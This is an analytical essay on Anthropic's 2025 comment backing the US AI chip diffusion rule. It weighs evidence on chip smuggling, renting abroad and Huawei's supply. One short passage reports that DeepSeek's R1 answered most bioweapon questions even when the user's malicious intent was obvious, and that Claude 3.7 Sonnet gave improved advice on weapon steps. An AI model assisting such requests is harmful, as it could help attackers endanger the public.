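Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based its case for the diffusion rule on national security. In its comment to BIS of 29 April 2025, which was entirely about export controls, it called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and asked the administration to keep the rule on schedule and tighten parts of it. Google, which had given export controls two paragraphs, objected to the rule's costs for American cloud companies and did not estimate its security benefits.

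### The argument from computing power

Anthropic's main argument has five steps:

1. Powerful AI may arrive by late 2026 or 2027, and the first nation to develop it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. What an AI system can do depends largely on the computing power used to train it.
3. China cannot make enough good chips of its own.
4. Smugglers are easing that shortage by moving American chips through third countries.
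5. The United States therefore needs a worldwide licence requirement, and needs it before powerful AI arrives.

Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does and work on their own for days or weeks. It gave inconsistent dates for their arrival. In a web summary of its March submission to the White House, Anthropic expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027", but in the April comment it put them 18 to 36 months away, which could mean as late as spring 2028.

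Export controls mostly delay a rival, so their value depends on when the most important AI systems appear. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry, and the controls might hold it back by only a few years. A three-year delay matters a great deal if those systems appear during it, and much less if they appear in 2035. Anthropic did not explain how the first nation to build them would turn an early lead into a lasting one.

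For the second step, Anthropic relied on scaling laws, the regular relationship researchers have found between a model's performance and its size, training data and training computation. It added that the advantage would grow because countries under the controls could buy only chips below a fixed threshold, while American chips kept improving. By 2027, it argued, training on the older chips might cost ten times as much.

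That figure fits Anthropic's other numbers. The rule's main threshold, a TPP of 4,800, is just below the TPP of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip, and doubling every two years from 2020 to 2027 gives a factor of about eleven. But the estimate applies only to a country that depends on American chips below the threshold. Anthropic's table lists a Huawei chip that is two and a half times as fast as the A100, although it uses nearly twice the electricity.

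Two pieces of Anthropic's evidence for China's shortage are weaker than they look. Anthropic quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his main constraint and said that Chinese laboratories might need two to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same results. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's public summary the next day, attributed this multiple to chip restrictions. In the passage quoted to BIS, however, Liang reached the higher figure by also counting less efficient use of data.

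Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's estimates that American laboratories were increasing their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese ones threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow more than fourfold in three years. But Anthropic dated the Chinese slowdown to late 2021, about a year before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls did not start the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it.

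The smuggling cases Anthropic cited also varied in relevance. In one, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. That is about $230 a chip, while Anthropic itself put the price of an H100 at roughly $23,500, so these were clearly not chips for training advanced models. A more relevant case was in Singapore, where, according to Anthropic, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The argument for worldwide caps depends heavily on how many chips reached China this way, which these cases do not establish.

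### The offshoring argument

Anthropic's second argument did not depend on chip smuggling. The company expected cheap energy and government money abroad to draw AI data centres out of the United States unless export controls kept them there. It warned that within three to five years, Americans might depend on foreign data centres to run their AI models and perhaps to train them.

Anthropic compared this prospect with earlier losses of US industry. The US share of world chip production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Anthropic also described solar panels and lithium-ion batteries as industries that began in the United States, although Sony first commercialized lithium-ion batteries in Japan in 1991. By 2025, according to Anthropic, Chinese firms controlled more than 90 percent of the solar panel industry and 80 percent of battery production capacity. Anthropic argued that chips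 and electrical grid equipment were too scarce for companies to build both at home and abroad, and that the rule's location requirements and country caps would lead them to build in the United States. Foreign governments that wanted advanced computing would then, in its view, have to invest in American infrastructure and comply with American controls.

The comparison with solar panels is imperfect because Chinese companies took over that industry, whereas American companies would own many of the AI data centres built abroad. Anthropic wanted construction to happen "in America and by American firms", but these are different aims. A Google data centre in Warsaw would be built by an American firm outside America, and the rule's limits on Google's foreign share served only the aim of building in America.

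Location matters more if a host government might interfere. In its 6 March 2025 reply to the White House's request for ideas, Anthropic (2025) warned that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies with abundant, cheap energy. Moving model development or weights to such countries could expose them to theft, disruption or coercion, and American ownership of the building would not remove that risk. But the risk is a much better reason to limit chip exports to the Persian Gulf states than to Poland or Switzerland, which were in the same tier.

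Electricity complicates the offshoring argument. Anthropic projected in March that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. Without the extra power, it said, American developers might have to move operations overseas or postpone research. A limit on foreign data centres would keep developers from moving overseas but would not give them more electricity at home.

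### What Anthropic asked for

Most of Anthropic's April requests repeated those it made in March, but its support for the rule had become firmer. In March it suggested changes and described one part of the rule as a foundation for further policy. By late April, with the 15 May compliance date approaching, it explicitly asked the administration to preserve the rule.

| Subject | To the White House, March 2025 | To BIS, April 2025 |
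|---|---|---|
| The diffusion rule as a whole | No explicit request to keep it | Keep it, with no pause during revision |
| Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China | Restrict it | Praise for the new restriction |
| Tier 2 orders below 1,700 H100s | Lower the limit | Lower the limit |
| Agreements between governments | Require them before high-risk countries host large data centres | The same, and let countries earn more chips |
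| Model weights | Restrict exports of certain weights | The same |
| BIS | More money for enforcement | More money, analysis and monitoring |

Anthropic opposed a pause because it expected Chinese companies to stockpile chips while the government revised the rule. It cited the H20 chip. Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion before the administration restricted the chip in April 2025. These orders show that buyers hurry when they expect a restriction, but they were legal, direct purchases, so they do not show how much stockpiling went on through third countries. The rule's four-month wait between publication and compliance had already given buyers time to stockpile.

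Anthropic's request about small orders concerned the LPP exception for Tier 2 buyers. Anthropic said that an order of 1,700 H100s, which it valued at roughly $40 million, would proceed without review. Its public summary explained that people could make repeated purchases just under the limit.

The yearly limit applied to a buyer's whole corporate group, but a smuggler could have evaded it by buying through several shell companies if nobody discovered that they had a common owner. Thirty such companies could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a Tier 2 country's whole default allowance for three years.

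A lower limit would have forced the smuggler to set up more companies, but it would also have required more universities and ordinary businesses to apply for licences. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off. It named no figure and proposed that the End-User Review Committee, an interagency body that vets foreign companies, set the limit.

Anthropic asked for agreements between governments that would have tightened the rule for some countries and loosened it for others. A country at high risk of smuggling would have needed an agreement before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would have required the country to align its export controls with US controls, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. In April Anthropic added measures against remote access by China. It also suggested that countries with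 strong security and export controls be allowed to change tiers. The rule already allowed BIS to double a country's cap in return for assurances, but it had no defined route into Tier 1.

On model weights, Anthropic asked only for "appropriate export restrictions" on certain ones. It did not say which, or whether the rule's existing weight control was adequate. Its March submission explained the concern more fully, saying that the theft of a single leading model could significantly harm the entire export control regime, because the thief would obtain the product of chips it could not legally buy. Anthropic asked for closer cooperation between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new security standards for AI data centres. IAPS, a think tank that also commented on the rule, called stolen weights a potential "compute shortcut" for adversaries. IAPS expected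 the administration to write a successor to the rule, an outcome Anthropic hoped to avoid.

Anthropic also took its case to Congress. Axios (2025) reported in March that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark were to meet several committees, including the House select committee on China, to urge stronger export controls.

### Common ground with Google

Anthropic and Google disagreed over the caps but wanted several of the same things from the government. Both asked for more resources for BIS and for action on smuggling. Both also wanted other countries to help enforce the controls, although Google spoke only of "robust international engagement" while Anthropic proposed specific conditions. They agreed that faster permits for power lines would help companies build in the United States.

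On security, both also favoured sharing more threat information between government and industry, and recommended work on confidential computing, a technique that keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it.

The two companies disagreed about how many transactions BIS should examine. Google wanted simpler and faster licensing, while Anthropic wanted more orders to need a licence. A larger BIS with modern systems could have done some of both. But more funding would not have resolved the dispute over how many chips a US provider could place in India or Brazil, because BIS would still have had to apply the rule's percentage limits.

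### Rival states and weapons

In its comment, Anthropic describes the danger as a rival government using AI to gain military or economic power, or an attacker using it to make weapons. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon. In a footnote, the company added that the model still made several critical errors, which limited how much it could help. In March Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious.

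These findings support the chip caps less directly than the argument about China does. A terrorist who wants advice from a model needs an account or a downloaded copy, not thousands of H100s. The diffusion rule restricted neither ordinary online access to models nor published weights, though it might have reduced the danger from models such as R1 by slowing the companies that train them.

Anthropic did not argue that AI might escape human control. It came closest in its March submission, where it asked the government to study the security needed "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own. Anthropic may have left the argument out because the administration had declared American dominance in AI as its goal and was more likely to be persuaded by an argument about competition with China.

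The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of continued AI development, supported the rule for partly different reasons. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) summarizes the comment it sent to BIS, dated 14 May, the day after the agency announced it would not enforce the rule. MIRI endorsed the general approach as a way to improve national security and reduce catastrophic risks. It also discussed the role export controls could play in a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development, and proposed changes to the computing allocations and the treatment of open-weight models.

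MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later described such a halt in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict AI training to stop dangerous advances in capability while leaving current, safe applications available.

A government that knows where the large clusters are could use that knowledge to stay ahead of China or to enforce a halt to AI development. This is probably why Anthropic and MIRI could both support the diffusion rule. But the rule put no limit on the size of models that American companies trained in the United States. If the main danger is loss of control, directing more chips to American developers could make it happen sooner, unless the government also restrains those developers. Anthropic saw faster American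 progress as a benefit of the rule.

### Nvidia's reply and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic's most quoted sentence was about smugglers who hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. A spokesperson for Nvidia, whose sales the rule would have restricted, replied on 1 May 2025 that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way.

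In *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, Combs (2025) traced both stories to the technology press. In 2022, Chinese customs officers found 202 Intel processors and nine mobile phones inside a woman's false belly. A report the following year described how the Hong Kong authorities had stopped people moving 70 graphics cards in a cargo box of live lobsters. Combs pointed out that neither shipment contained hardware comparable to the chips in AI data centres, and that Nvidia's newest Blackwell system is about the size of a car.

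The incidents were reported events, but Anthropic used them badly. Chinese officers stopped the woman, which suggests that she was evading Chinese import rules. Neither case shows that smugglers were getting large numbers of AI chips past American controls. Nvidia's answer was also incomplete because it did not address the shell companies or the Singapore case, which mattered much more to Anthropic's argument.

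Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* that Anthropic responded that national security "is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that smuggling through shell companies was well documented. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would force the American chip industry to retreat from the rest of the world if it took effect without significant changes, and that Huawei was already stepping in.

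Anthropic stood to gain from the rule. The controls would have limited access to chips for DeepSeek and other foreign developers it competes with. Anthropic also told BIS that the supply of chips was holding back American laboratories, and keeping chips from going abroad would have made them easier for those laboratories to get. But Anthropic rents its computing power from the cloud companies that would have borne the rule's costs and might have passed some on. It would also have had to meet the rule's security standards wherever it stored the weights of its most capable models abroad.

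Nvidia's interest was at least as plain, because every cap reduced the number of chips it could sell. Its dismissal of smuggling also looks weaker now. An Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) said that Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The suspicion is unproven, but unlike the lobster story, it concerns data-centre chips on a commercial scale.

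### Anthropic's ties to Google

Google was an investor in Anthropic when the two companies gave the administration opposite advice. It had invested $2 billion in 2023 and another $1 billion in early 2025, according to *Google to supply AI chips to Anthropic in multibillion-dollar deal* (Alba, Ludlow and Metz, 2025). Anthropic trained and ran Claude, which competes with Google's Gemini models, on both Google's and Amazon's clouds. If dependence on cloud providers had determined Anthropic's policy, the company would presumably have opposed the rule or kept quiet.

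The relationship has since grown. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to one million of its TPU chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. News Ghana's *Google Commits Up to US$40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that in a further agreement in April 2026, Google promised $10 billion in cash at once and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Under the agreement, Anthropic was also to receive five gigawatts of computing capacity through Google Cloud and the chipmaker Broadcom, starting in 2027.

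Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that, according to an amended filing of 17 November 2026, Google would own 13.7 percent of Anthropic after its public offering. That stake would be worth about $125 billion to $140 billion at the proposed share price. The shares carry no votes, so Google cannot use them to direct Anthropic's policy. Google may have more influence as a supplier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

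Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering.

Because of these ties, the diffusion rule would have affected the two companies in ways that neither discussed in 2025. Suppose Google owned one million TPUs as powerful as its Trillium chip and ran them for Anthropic in the United States. These chips would have added about 930,000 H100-equivalents to Google's worldwide total. As a Universal Validated End User, Google could then have placed about 65,000 more H100-equivalents in any one Tier 2 country, provided it stayed within its other limits. Anthropic's demand in the United States would thus have helped Google expand abroad, but if Anthropic had needed much of its new capacity in Tier 2 countries, it would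 have faced the same limits as Google.

### Later statements on chip exports

After BIS abandoned the rule, Anthropic focused on sales to China itself. It had praised the administration's restriction on the H20 in April 2025, but the administration reversed that restriction in the summer. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, welcomed the administration's plans for data centres and energy but called strict export controls a crucial next step.

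The administration then moved to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100, has more memory, and has a TPP more than six times the H20's. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei called the plan "crazy" at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His objection was consistent with the 2025 comment, but the policy he opposed had weakened the case for the diffusion rule, because a cap on exports to Poland or India does much less to keep such chips from Chinese companies if they can buy H200s legally.

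BIS finally refused Anthropic's main request in November 2026, when a new rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule restricts remote access to advanced chips by companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. In April 2025, Anthropic had asked for agreements requiring high-risk countries to act against such access, but BIS imposed the restriction itself.

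## Would caps on other countries have kept chips from China?

BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so nobody can observe what its caps would have done, but later evidence can partly test what its supporters and critics predicted. Anthropic expected the caps to reduce the number of American chips that Chinese companies could use, by making it harder to smuggle chips through third countries or rent them there. That prediction is right only if many chips were reaching Chinese users through capped countries, in orders too large for the rule's exemptions.

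Google wrote only that the effects "may be counterproductive", but TechNet and Nvidia feared that American companies would lose the capped countries' markets to other suppliers, and Nvidia named Huawei. Chinese manufacturers could have taken these markets only if they had enough chips to export and Tier 2 buyers were willing to buy them. The rule could also have kept chips from China while giving Huawei new customers.

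### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then drew values at random from these ranges many times and combined the results.

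The estimate from the supply end has a median of 530,000, and the one from the selling end has a median of 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two calculations start from different evidence. But the first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put between 10 and 80 percent. Its central value of 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody knows the rate for chips.

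Two other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". CNAS combined this with other reporting to estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added a figure for 2025.

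| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converts it | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

All figures are H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. The estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS and Epoch AI modelled the dealers partly on CNAS's work. They are also sensitive to single events. News of one criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

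According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the prices in the largest smuggling prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may have held no controlled chips, and customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but the gap is about what one would expect if Malaysia was a main route for smuggled chips.

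Only some of this smuggling is relevant to the diffusion rule. The 2024 shipments came before the rule, and companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 480,000. If smuggling continued at an even pace all year, about 300,000 of those crossed the border after 15 May.

### The main cases

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

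In the larger one, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Prosecutors say the employees sold the servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth as reaching China, in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean prosecutors believe at least half of the total did.

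The other case concerns the Singapore company Megaspeed. Epoch AI relied on Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown where they went, so Epoch AI allowed for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China.

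The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) confirmed that the US government is investigating the company but announced no charges. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and that BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in June 2025. *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* (2026), from the Italian site Notizie.it, reports that the US government has put the company on its trade blacklist.

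According to the same statement, 17 defendants have been charged in six investigations since Trump took office, for allegedly smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. In one case, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s sold through the company Hao Global reached China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* also reports the recent arrest of a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarizes court records from five prosecutions, which describe companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

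Smaller shipments also get through. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

### What the caps and the exemption would have caught

The size of the biggest cases supports Anthropic's argument. Megaspeed's missing chips alone would have been more than twice a Tier 2 country's three-year default allowance. A Singaporean company without validated status would have needed a licence for orders of that size, and its purchases would soon have used up Malaysia's allowance. BIS would also have had a reason to ask what had happened to the earlier chips before approving more.

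But licences help only if officials use them to stop shipments. Tom's Hardware cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large deliveries for eight months after Nvidia put the parent company on its "no sell" list. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission. If so, officials allowed exports to a group they were already investigating.

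Inspections can fail too. One broker told reporters that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of his $120 million order because it was so large, yet Epoch AI still counts his 2,400 chips among those diverted. Smugglers could also have moved their buying to Tier 1 countries, where locally based companies faced no cap.

Anthropic was especially worried about the exemption for orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year. Judging by the cases as alleged, the exemption would have made little difference. The four schemes on Epoch AI's list that fall below the limit add up to about 1,750 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the total. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s were just over the limit.

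But these are totals for whole schemes, and a scheme might have bought its chips over two years or through several companies. Small purchases are also less likely to attract investigators or journalists. If every smuggled chip missing from the public allegations came from a buyer below the limit, the exemption would have let through more than half of all smuggled chips, on Epoch AI's central estimate. The true share could lie anywhere between these extremes, because none of the three estimates breaks smuggled chips down by the size of the original order.

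The sales that reporters have seen inside China do not show how large the smuggled shipments were. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, but a smuggler can split a very large shipment into orders of that size after it arrives.

Smugglers would have adapted to the rule as well. To move 300,000 H100-equivalents in a year entirely through the exemption, they would have needed about 180 shell companies, each buying its full allowance. Certifying all those purchases would have taken a lot of paperwork, but smugglers could perhaps have managed it, since the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in 2024. Lowering the limit would have guarded against this, but most of the chips in the known cases seem to have been shipped in much larger orders.

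### Renting chips abroad

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies could use advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting them in Malaysia, until BIS restricted the practice in November 2026. Estimates of smuggling exclude rented chips because they never enter China.

ChinaTalk's figures suggest that renting may be the larger of the two routes:

| Source of computing power for Chinese companies | H100-equivalents, median | 90 percent range |
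|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

On these medians, rented chips supply 36 percent of the total and smuggled ones 16 percent. ChinaTalk called its estimate of the rented share "the mother of all uncertainties". It assigned ranges to known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier to account for projects that nobody has found.

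The companies that have better figures do not publish them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers, presumably including Google, what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. BIS gave no figure when it announced its restriction, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI computing power.

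ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Reports from Malaysia suggest that companies could avoid this delay by carrying the data in person. According to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal found that Chinese engineers had flown there in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, until the Malaysian host asked it to register locally to avoid scrutiny.

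Much larger companies may have done the same. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reporting in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

The caps would have affected renting mainly by making chips scarcer. Ordinary licences could have supplied Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand with a combined total of about 200,000 H100s over three years, or twice that with government assurances. Validated cloud providers could have added more. Since the rule still allowed most renting, Chinese companies might have kept most of their access by outbidding local customers, leaving businesses in Malaysia short of chips. They could also have rented in Tier 1 countries or the United States, where no cap applied.

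The 1,700-chip exemption would have been a minor loophole for Chinese customers seeking to rent chips. A small cloud company could have bought its full allowance and rented it all to a Chinese customer, but supplying a million H100s this way would have taken about 600 such companies. Large providers with validated status would have been a much bigger loophole.

The evidence on renting supports Anthropic's diagnosis better than it supports the caps. Chinese companies seem to get a great deal of computing power from third countries, but a rule about who the customer is would address that more directly than a limit on how many chips a country can hold.

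### What Chinese manufacturers can supply

Whether the caps would have helped Huawei depends first on how many chips it had to sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in computing power, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, that figure would reach only 6 percent.

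Huawei has nevertheless produced more chips than some analysts thought likely. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, assumed production of 800,000 chips in 2025, a "very aggressive" figure that was double the highest public estimate. CFR calculated that Huawei's computing power would still fall to about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. Epoch AI has since adopted 800,000 as its central estimate for 2025, and its forecast of Huawei's 2026 share is almost identical.

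By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba had sold about 470,000 AI chips, Baidu 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. Many of these chips are weak, so all of Huawei's Chinese competitors together had supplied only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 700,000 from Huawei.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at low-precision arithmetic, but it also costs more. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, often limits how fast a finished model runs. A Tier 2 customer who wanted to run models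 rather than train them might therefore have found the Huawei chip more competitive than its arithmetic speed suggests.

Chinese chips are less attractive than Western ones because they use more electricity and have worse software. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built from Huawei's earlier 910C chips needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's equivalent for the same computing power. China has electricity to spare, but many other countries do not, and Goujon and colleagues expect projects using Chinese chips to struggle there. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects even Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Huawei hardware had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

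Huawei could not easily have made more chips for export either. Its 2025 chips relied on processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects these stocks to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make enough processor dies for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, but they expect a memory shortage to limit how many Huawei can finish.

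### What Tier 2 countries wanted and bought

Almost everything known about Huawei's exports dates from mid-2025. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei had approached buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei offered them the older 910B in the "low thousands" and kept the more powerful 910C for customers in China, although foreigners could remotely rent a 910C system in China. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* says that Huawei had not yet closed any deals.

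These offers were very small. ChinaTalk counts a 910B as about a third of an H100, so 5,000 of them would have matched one buyer's yearly exemption.

Malaysia came closest to buying Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 a minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to deploy them, but her office soon withdrew the remarks. Huawei told Fortune that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

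Tier 2 governments wanted far more American chips than the caps would have allowed. The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed deals for more than a million Nvidia and AMD chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an arrangement that would let the UAE alone import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if none were more powerful than an H100, that would be ten times as many chips in one year as the default allowance permitted in three.

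This is good evidence for TechNet's claim that the caps would not have met demand, but it also shows that Huawei could have supplied little of the shortfall. If the UAE's chips were Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, a single year's deliveries would provide about 40 percent more computing power than Huawei's whole output for 2026, so a capped UAE could not have replaced them with Chinese chips in that period.

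The United States had required licences for AI chips going to the Gulf states since 2023, and in July 2025 BIS had still not approved shipments for the new deals, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The two governments had kept pursuing American chips anyway. This is probably the closest thing to a test of the caps, but it is imperfect, since a government that expects its licence eventually will behave differently from one facing a fixed limit.

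American pressure may have held down Huawei's sales too. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, then softened the warning. Governments that avoided Huawei because of this pressure might still have wanted its chips, and Saudi Arabia reportedly remained interested.

Huawei has grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. The report attributes the growth to demand from Chinese companies, which does not rule out some sales abroad.

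### The longer-term risk

Google's worry is more plausible in the long run. A country that cannot count on American chips has a reason to look for alternatives, even if they are poor at first, and early customers would help Huawei improve its software. Egan argues that relying too heavily on restrictions risks alienating allies and encouraging rival supply chains, although she also says smuggling has eroded the American lead. In 2025, some Trump administration officials wanted to approve the Gulf deals quickly so that Huawei could not lock in customers, while others thought Nvidia's dominance gave Washington the leverage to demand stricter security.

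China's response to the 2022 controls shows that such incentives can work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese developers, who had treated Nvidia as the safe default, came to see a "non-NVIDIA first" approach as rational. But China had a huge home market, a domestic chip designer and close to $100 billion from a state investment fund. Brazil or Poland would have had none of these. China also had strong reasons to build its own chips whether or not the United States capped sales to Brazil. The caps would have given Huawei more potential customers abroad, but it could not yet supply them.

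Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory may ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory of this kind to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, though it expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to grow. The rule's country allowances ran only to the end of 2027, so they covered the years when Huawei was least able to exploit them, and similar caps in the 2030s would carry more risk.

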